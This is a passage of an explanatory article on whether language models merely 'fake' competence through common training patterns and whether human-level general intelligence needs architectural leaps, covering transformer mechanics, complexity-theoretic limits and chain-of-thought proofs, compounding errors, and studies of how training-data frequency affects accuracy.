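# Architectural leaps to human-level general intelligence, and the claim that language models are "faking it"

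## The two claims and the background they need

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about whether such programs can reach human-level general intelligence, roughly the breadth of ability that a capable adult has. Many critics doubt it for two reasons, which they usually give together. They argue that the models succeed mainly where the patterns they need are common in their training data, and that only a fundamental change of design would take them further.

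The user zelphirkalt summarized the position in a March 2026 comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The user expected "another 2-3 major leaps in architectures" before AI models reach human-level general intelligence, "if they ever reach it", and added that so far the models can often "fake it" when things are statistically common in their training data. The discussion seems to have followed the news, in Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had found investors for an alternative to products like ChatGPT.

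Another participant argued that the real bottleneck is that models stop learning when training ends. zelphirkalt answered that further learning would not help. In this view, models consider only what their training data make likely and cannot deduce conclusions from facts, so they will miss events that are rare or absent in the data but bound to happen. One participant asked for an example. Another replied that a person would be just as unprepared for a car suddenly appearing in the living room, a fair warning against holding models to a standard that people do not meet.

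### Two claims and an inference

The *competence claim* is that models succeed mainly where the needed patterns are common in their training data. The *architecture claim* is that human-level general intelligence needs one or more architectural leaps beyond the current design. A model's architecture is the layout of its computation: its layers, memory and the connections between them. An architectural leap is a change to the architecture that gives a model an ability it would not gain from more data, computing power or training with the old design. The comment also contains an inference from the first claim to the second: models depend on common patterns because of their design, so the design has to change.

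Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, made the same argument at length about the models of that year. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term Goertzel helped to popularize. Goertzel called the models "closed-scope", meaning that they could handle a wider range of tasks than any one person, but only kinds of tasks that people had already put on the Internet. Goertzel traced many of their weaknesses to their architecture and concluded that gradual improvement would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. This leaves open the possibility that the same architecture could get there with unlimited resources. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, goes further, arguing that no single architectural advance can produce AGI because general intelligence also depends on evolution, institutions and incentives.

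Either claim could be true and the other false. If a model handles only the combinations of words that its training covered well, better training might fix this without a new architecture. A test called SCAN offers a small example. A network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and is then tested on combinations left out of its training. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network with a standard current architecture on a stream of many different artificial tasks. It then recombined familiar elements about as accurately as people do, and with similar errors. Lake and Baroni had changed the training but not the architecture. The experiment was small and artificial, and other teams got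 good results on such tests by adjusting the architecture, so it shows only that this kind of weakness can have more than one fix.

A model might instead solve unfamiliar problems as well as any person but keep no memory from one day to the next. The competence claim would be false of that model, but the architecture claim would still be true if no amount of further training could give it lasting memory.

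The word "fake" raises a separate difficulty because it concerns how a model arrives at its output. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a pre-written answer to every question a judge might ask. Its conversation would pass for an adult's, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, since it only looks up answers. Millière and Buckner propose taking as the null hypothesis that language models work like Blockhead, then looking for evidence against it. The hypothesis deserves a test because neural networks can memorize random labels for millions of items, where there is no principle to learn. Interpolation, which predicts a new case from its similarity to training cases, lies between pure lookup and the use of general rules.

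Millière and Buckner also name an error that critics make, the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a model cannot reason because it merely predicts the next word or performs linear algebra. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony, since it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The critic also needs evidence that a system that predicts words or performs linear algebra cannot reason.

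### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Almost all current language models use a neural network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, split "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". This splitting can cause errors that look like failures of thought. GPT-3, for example, had a single token for 940 but split 941 into 9 and 41, which partly explains why such models struggled with long sums.

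The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Modern transformers then pass these vectors through dozens of stacked layers. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) describes how each layer computes three new vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens, and converts the results into attention scores that add up to 1. It then mixes those tokens' values in proportion to their scores. In "the cat was hungry because it had not eaten", the vector for "it" can therefore take on information from "cat". Finally, the layer transforms each vector separately and passes the results to the next layer.

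From the final vector of the last token, the model computes one number for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these numbers, z₁ to z_V, into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same probabilities also give the probability of a whole text, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) sets out:

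P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Older statistical models estimated such probabilities by counting how often word combinations occurred. A transformer computes them instead, so it can give a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has ever written. "Common in the training data" must therefore refer to patterns rather than whole sentences, and critics and defenders often disagree about how abstract a pattern can be before using it no longer counts as "faking".

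The model's weights are the numbers that govern all these steps. They start out random, and pretraining sets them. The model predicts the next token of a passage from a very large body of text. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model its grammar, factual knowledge and familiarity with many kinds of task, but no preference for true or useful text over false or useless text.

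Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful outputs. In the version that made chatbots practical, people rank several answers to one prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the training software adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as a correct number or working code. This complicates the competence claim, because a model trained on its own successful attempts may often produce outputs that were rare in the original text, and then it is no longer clear which data the claim is about.

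After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still adapt to the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. For example, if it is given a few English sentences with French translations and then a new English sentence, it will translate the new one. The window has a maximum length, partly because the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the length.

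Each token passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It gives the model more steps, because the model can read what it has written and build on it. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, notes, tools and memory. A harness for programming might run the model's code, return the error messages, save notes to a file, and load them into the context window the next day.

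### Where architecture ends

Replacing attention with another mechanism changes the architecture, rewarding correct proofs changes the training method, and adding a notes file changes the harness. Only a change of architecture can directly confirm the architecture claim, and only if the old design could not have gained the same ability some other way. Several important cases are hard to classify.

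Chain of thought needs no new layers or connections, yet many people count it as a turning point. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries that led to current models, including the transformer in 2017, reinforcement learning from human rankings in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. The list has two landmarks after the transformer, and neither is a change of architecture. A forecast of "2-3 major leaps" can therefore describe quite different futures, depending on whether only changes of architecture count as leaps.

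People also disagree about whether a system with added tools or a new learning rule is still a language model. Goertzel counted a language model that calls on a mathematics program as one if it coordinates the work and does most of the thinking, but did not count a system in which it is one component among many. Goertzel also excluded any successor that replaced backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a model's weights, with a significantly different learning algorithm. Under the definitions above, that would be a change of training method, so whether a critic is right could depend on which definition is used. Goertzel conceded that borderline cases could stretch the category until it meant nothing.

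The most consequential dispute is about memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a long-term memory might be a small add-on module whose weights keep changing with experience. This would change the architecture only modestly, since most of the model would remain an ordinary transformer. Developers more often rely on long context windows and on search tools that fetch documents. The paper calls these "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a weakness, and argues that they use a lot of computing power and break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If harnesses handled such tasks well, the architecture claim would lose one of its best examples.

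### Two definitions of general intelligence

The architecture claim also depends on what counts as human-level general intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization involved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarizes this as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles to measure this efficiency rather than skill itself, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. A high skill score is therefore weak evidence that a system can generalize.

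Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its performance in each ("proficiency"). They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results, and assign ten points to each of ten abilities, so that a score of 100 means AGI.

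| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

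Newer models have since replaced the ones scored here, but the pattern is still informative. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, only four were for knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning. The rest were for memory, the senses and speed. The three missing reasoning points were for induction and adaptation, the abilities closest to Chollet's definition. Adaptation includes working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

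A system could pass one standard and fail the other. Given enough data, a developer might train a model to full marks on all ten abilities, but it would still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard if each skill had taken a thousand times the experience a person needs. A model that quickly picks up new skills within its context window could do well by Chollet's standard and still score zero for memory storage, since it keeps nothing afterwards. The missing leap, if there is one, would be in learning from less data by Chollet's standard and most conspicuously in lasting memory by the Hendrycks standard.

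The ability profile also has problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a system score nine points for fast processing while retaining nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves open whether performance that depends on a person's prompting is enough. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while by others the systems still lacked essential abilities.

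### Origins of the critique

The critique is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They held that thought is systematic, so that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. In their view, a mind that builds thoughts out of reusable symbols explains this, unlike a network without such symbols. They allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, as a brain presumably does. By "architecture" they meant the organization of a mind's representations, so a transformer that learned to manipulate symbols could satisfy them with no change to its layers. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) turned the objection into one about training data. People told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", infer "frum" although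 both words are new to them. The popular networks of the time could not extend such a rule beyond the space of their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) added an early architecture claim, that adequate models of cognition probably lie in a less explored part of the space of possible networks. In one example, which also appears in Marcus (2003), people are shown binary numbers that each map to themselves and asked to continue the pattern. They answer 1111 for 1111, even though every number in the training list ended in 0.

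In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the critique its best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. A stochastic parrot imitates text statistically without understanding it. This criticism is more about meaning than generalization, and a person can accept it without having a view on how many new architectures are needed. The older argument also didn't establish what networks can and cannot compute. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves complained in 1988 that researchers applied plenty of mathematics to neural networks but had not used it to find the networks' limits.

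## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about missing mathematics mostly no longer applies. Computer scientists now prove which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. Their results bear on the strongest form of the architecture claim, zelphirkalt's view that language models cannot deduce conclusions from facts. If the design ruled out deduction, no training data could teach a model to do it.

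Some early proofs showed that a transformer can carry out any computation if the numbers inside it have unlimited precision. Others found severe limits, but for transformers with a cruder kind of attention than real models use. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) uses assumptions closer to practice.

### One pass through the layers

Merrill and Sabharwal analysed a transformer that reads n tokens and answers after a single pass through a fixed number of layers. They let the precision of its numbers grow with the logarithm of n, which is enough to record a position in the text but not to store the whole text in one vector. They proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰.

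TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate takes in zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate does so if more than half of them are. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it under three restrictions. The longest path from input to output must have the same number of gates for every input length n. The total number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A simple procedure must be able to produce the circuit for each n. In effect, TC⁰ contains the problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, that many processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds.

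*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, outlines how the proofs work. The mathematician builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then joins the circuits together. Attention has to average up to n numbers, and the circuit uses the majority gates to do this. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too.

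If standard assumptions hold, some problems outside TC⁰ are problems of deduction. One is to decide whether a list of facts and if-then rules, such as "if A and B, then C", can all be true together. The conclusion of one rule can be a premise of the next, so the chain of deductions can grow with the input, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

The transformer architecture still permits deduction from unfamiliar premises in one pass, up to a limited depth. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes a description of any TC⁰ circuit and an input to it, and correctly computes the circuit's output. The circuit can express a combination of logical conditions that nobody has written down before.

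The limit also applies only when inputs are "large enough" and the transformer must be right every time. A transformer could solve every short case of a problem outside TC⁰, and most of the long ones, without contradicting the theorem.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, which makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens. They conjecture that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. If so, an architecture that escaped the limit in a single pass might be harder to train at scale. They also suggest, without evidence, that the limit may help learning by narrowing the range of solutions.

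### Five objects and a long series of swaps

A simple puzzle shows where the limit lies. Five objects, A to E, stand in a row. Someone reads out a long series of swaps, such as "positions 1 and 2" and then "positions 2 and 5", and asks for the final order, which a patient child could work out with five cups.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a slightly more general version, in which each instruction can rearrange all five objects. The version with only swaps is just as hard, because any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this puzzle is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of n. With four or fewer objects, the rearrangements have a simpler algebraic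 structure that lets circuits of constant depth solve the puzzle.

Logarithmic depth is enough because swaps can be combined in pairs. One processor works out the joint effect of the first and second swaps while another does the third and fourth, and each later round combines the previous round's results in the same way. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so no fixed number of these rounds is enough for every length.

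The claim that one pass cannot track the swaps depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different classes. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. If they are the same, a sufficiently wide transformer with constant depth could track the swaps in one pass at any length. A proof that they differ would also show that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ differs from P as an open question in August 2026.

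Two results from the following months show how uncertain such assumptions can be. For decades, researchers had derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false. All the hardness results that depended on it lost their support. Similarly, an unexpected constant-depth circuit could in principle show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

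In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that these may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. The assumption behind the swaps result therefore remains unproved.

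Some limits on a single pass don't depend on unproven assumptions. Real models use numbers with a fixed precision, typically 16 or 32 bits, regardless of input length. Li and colleagues proved that one pass with fixed precision stays within AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. So a fixed-precision model that answers in one pass will also fail at this task once the string is long enough.

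Even the unconditional result has little bearing on strings of everyday length, and the same is true of the result about swaps. If a network used one layer for each round of pairwise combination, twenty layers would be enough for a million swaps, and large models have dozens of layers. The theorem therefore does not rule out such a model tracking a thousand swaps in one pass. If the model fails to do so, the more likely reason is that training did not find the right weights.

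### What written steps add

All these results concern a model that answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their proof no longer applies when the model can read its own earlier output. A chain of thought allows exactly that. In the swaps puzzle, the model can write the new order after each swap:

| Swap | Order that the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
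| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Positions 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

To write each line, the model needs only the line before it and the next swap. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, which makes 1,200 cases, however long the series is. A transformer can handle any of them in one pass, and it makes a new pass for every token it writes.

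The example also matters for the competence claim. There are 10²⁰ possible series of 20 swaps, so almost every series a model is given will be new to it. But each step is one of 1,200 cases that could have appeared many times in its training data. A model that was reliable only on familiar steps could still solve a vast number of unfamiliar problems, if it chose the right steps and made no mistakes.

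Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. Any circuit with T gates can run on a transformer that writes about T steps. At each step the model looks up the values of the two earlier gates that feed the next one, computes the new value and writes it down. The first layer can then read that value on the next pass, so the computation can have more sequential steps than the model has layers. This also explains an earlier experiment in which a model prompted to write a row of dots in place of its reasoning did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model more tokens but recorded no intermediate results.

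The number of steps matters a great deal. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with it, and later papers refined the picture:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Problems that a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
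| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the swaps, but none that needs much more than n² time |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

The table assumes precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In the second row, log n tokens of written reasoning don't raise the limit, because a circuit can examine every possible chain of thought in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written. This adds only a fixed amount to the circuit's depth. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so if each written token could be one of two symbols, there would be about a million possible chains. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a slightly looser limit for this case, the class L of problems that a computer can solve with a very small working memory.

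The fourth row includes the problem of facts and if-then rules. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, but it records each of the machine's moves in one written step. From these steps it computes the machine's current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine left.

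These proofs contradict the view that a transformer is structurally unable to deduce. They also show that written steps can lift the limits of a single pass without an architectural leap. Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly before answering, are another way to get more steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares them with written reasoning.

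The proofs involve idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention and a small change to the way the layers rescale their numbers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof established the last row for softmax attention, the kind used in practice. Real models also have a limited context window, so they cannot write indefinitely, although ordinary computers have limited memory too. The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as a power of n is probably impractical. In 2025, other researchers worked out *lower bounds* on the length of the reasoning for several common problems, which imply that clever training cannot always shorten it.

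### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Li and colleagues, for instance, choose the weights by hand and store the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each token's position. They also allow a different network for every input length.

They tested learning separately by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks, with a constant supply of new artificial examples. In one condition, the network learned to give only the final answer. In another, it learned to write the intermediate results first and could read them back. For the five-object task, these results were the orders reached so far. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five. Networks that wrote the steps did well even when they had few layers.

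Li and colleagues added a third condition to test whether the intermediate results helped only by giving the network more information to learn from. In this condition, the network had to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back. The results fit the theory well. The third condition helped somewhat on several tasks, but written steps worked much better on the three that seem to require many steps in sequence. The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, can be done in parallel, and shallow networks in the third condition could do it for moderately long inputs.

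The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model can work out what to write. The researchers designed each chain of thought, so the network never had to discover that recording the current order is a good way to solve the puzzle. A critic could accept every theorem in this area and still hold that models reason well only when their training has shown them how to break down similar problems. These proofs cannot settle whether that version of the competence claim is true.

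Inputs longer than those in training are a harder test of whether a network has learned a general method. Someone who has understood the swaps puzzle from series of 20 can also solve series of 200, apart from an occasional slip. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they trained separately for each length. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) cites two 2022 studies, by Anil and colleagues and by Delétang and colleagues, that found transformers fail to generalize to longer sequences. Many people took this as evidence of a fundamental limitation.

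Gray, whose own small transformers recovered part of a rule hidden from them in training, accepts the finding but disputes that conclusion. Gray thinks the failures come from how transformers represent positions and sequences, and do not show that transformers are unable to compute the rule. This is plausible. If a network learns a separate vector for each position and is trained on sequences of at most 100 tokens, its vector for position 101 is still random. The network may have learned the right operation but be unable to locate the right inputs for it.

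The theory gives some support to Gray's view. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction uses a single network for inputs of every length, with precision that grows as needed. It looks up earlier steps by a method that still works as the text grows longer. The architecture, at least in idealized form, can therefore express a general solution to the swaps puzzle. This does not establish whether ordinary training tends to find such solutions, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and trained models a central challenge for the field. If the cause is how the model handles positions, the fix might be a modest change to the architecture, much smaller than the leap critics have in mind.

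### Compounding errors

Written reasoning has an obvious weakness, since a long chain offers many chances to go wrong. LeCun turned this into a general argument against models that produce text one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and that the model can never recover. The probability that a text of n tokens is right is then

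P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. At 10,000 tokens it is less than one in 20,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is inherent in this way of generating text and that only a major redesign could fix it.

The arithmetic is correct, and the swaps puzzle nearly satisfies its assumptions. One wrong order makes all the later ones wrong, unless a second mistake cancels the first. In most writing, though, a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, and an awkward word early on does not make the conclusion false.

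Errors are also not independent. Suppose that each text has 1,000 tokens, and that one text in ten contains ten errors while the other nine contain none. The average error rate is still 0.001 per token, but 90% of the texts are right. When errors cluster in difficult problems, fewer texts contain errors than the formula predicts, but the difficult problems remain unsolved.

A model can also detect a contradiction in its work and correct it, sometimes with help from its harness. If the model corrects 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 per token, and the probability of a correct text of 1,000 tokens rises from 37% to 95%.

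But correcting a fixed share of errors only delays the decline. At 100,000 tokens, the same model would succeed less than 1% of the time. To get back to 95%, it would have to catch 99.95% of its errors. So LeCun's argument is a reasonable warning about very long tasks whose intermediate results nobody can check.

If a program can reliably recognize a correct answer, a model can keep trying until it produces one. A model that succeeds on 37% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 99% of the time. This works for a computer-checked proof, but not for a business plan whose flaws take years to appear.

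The formula isn't specific to transformers. It applies to any system that works in steps without correcting itself, including a person doing a long sum by hand. The result depends on how often a system makes mistakes and how many it repairs, and training or a better harness can change both without changing the architecture. LeCun's argument therefore supports the architecture claim only if transformers cannot learn to find and repair their own errors well enough.

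## How often a pattern occurs in training and how well it is learned

A transformer can in principle carry out almost any procedure, but what it learns depends on its training data, and web text mentions some numbers, countries and tasks far more often than others. If the competence claim is right, models should do better on the more common ones, even when the rarer ones are no harder. Researchers can test this on models with public training text by counting how often each item appears.

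### Numbers, facts and ciphers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether a model does arithmetic better with numbers that are more common in its training text. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often each number occurs in that text. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the least common tenth. For addition, overall accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. Difficulty may explain part of this, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply. But even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so the model had ample exposure to them. *Pythia*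 (2023), which compared models of different sizes trained on the same data, found that the link between frequency and accuracy emerged in the larger ones, perhaps because the smaller ones did badly on everything.

There is better causal evidence for facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each quiz question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The researchers then deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and compared smaller models trained with and without those documents. Without them, accuracy dropped substantially on questions that had originally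 had many matching documents. The researchers extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts, and found a search tool more promising.

Later models know much more, as GPT-5's high score for general knowledge suggests, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that existing evaluations can still hide failures on rare knowledge. Facts are a poor test of deduction, though, because nobody can work out something like where Dante was born. A person also has to have read or heard it.

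Tasks with a fixed rule are a fairer test. In a shift cipher, the writer moves each letter a set number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. Someone who can undo a shift of three can also undo a shift of two. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 could do the first but not the second. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, so it appears in many texts about ciphers. Other pairs of tasks showed similar gaps:

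| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

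The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, which is common in online forums, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one sentence fits the coded letters, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. A model that estimates this factor imprecisely will rely more on the second, which favours sentences that sound normal. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

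This is close to what critics mean by "faking it". McCoy and colleagues concluded only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They mostly asked the models to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Most of the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model formed words from the second letters of other words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. The gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Accuracy also still depended on the probability of the answer, and on the cipher it ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for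 the most probable.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) helps explain this mixture. When models worked through shift ciphers step by step, accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if each step carried a small chance of error. Accuracy rose again between 20 and 25, because moving one letter forward undoes a shift of 25. It also jumped at 13, which takes the most steps but is familiar from the web. The models seem to have both calculated and relied on familiarity.

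### The utility of a feature

None of this explains why frequency matters so much, or why larger models cope better with rare tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose a mechanism. Their simplest case is a small network that learns many tasks at once. Each task depends on several features of the input. A feature's strength, λ, is the amount by which the error on its task falls when the network represents it. All the tasks share one internal layer with room for N features, and N is the network's width. The researchers proved that the best network ranks every feature by its utility:

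u = π × λ

The network keeps the N features with the highest utility. Keeping a feature lowers the error on its own task by λ, so it lowers the average error by π × λ, where π is the task's frequency, or its share of the training examples. Because the tasks use separate features, these reductions add up, and the average error is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the largest reductions.

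Suppose that task A supplies 95% of the examples and task B 5%, and that the strength of each task's jth feature is 1/j². The ranking then begins:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | A's second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | A's third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | A's fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | B's first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | A's fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

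If each task has infinitely many features, a network with four features removes about 87% of the avoidable error on A and none on B. Adding a fifth feature, the first for B, removes about 61% of the avoidable error on B. B's second feature ranks tenth.

More data in the same proportions would not help the four-feature network learn B, because the ranking of features depends on those proportions. If B supplied 12% of the examples, its first feature would rank third and the network would learn it. If B supplied all of them, the network would learn B's first four features. The network can therefore learn B, but in the current mixture B's features rank too low to be among the four it learns.

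In this example, B's first feature enters the ranking after roughly √(π_A/π_B) features of A, so a network must be about ten times as wide to learn a task that is a hundred times rarer. If feature strengths fell more slowly, as 1/j, it would have to be about a hundred times as wide. Whether scaling is a practical way to learn rare tasks therefore depends on how much detail the common tasks contain.

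Huang and colleagues see a hint of the same limit in the formula that researchers use to predict the average error L of language models from the number of weights W and the amount of data D:

L = L₀ + a/W^α + b/D^β

With unlimited data the last term disappears, but a/W^α remains, so a small model keeps some error that only greater size can remove. With their α of about 0.46, ten times as many weights cut this term to roughly a third. They caution that the formula may not hold at such extremes.

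### How rare lessons survive

The ranking describes the best network, but training must reach that network one batch of examples at a time. A rare task may appear in one batch and then not again for hundreds of batches, while every batch in between adjusts the same weights for the common tasks.

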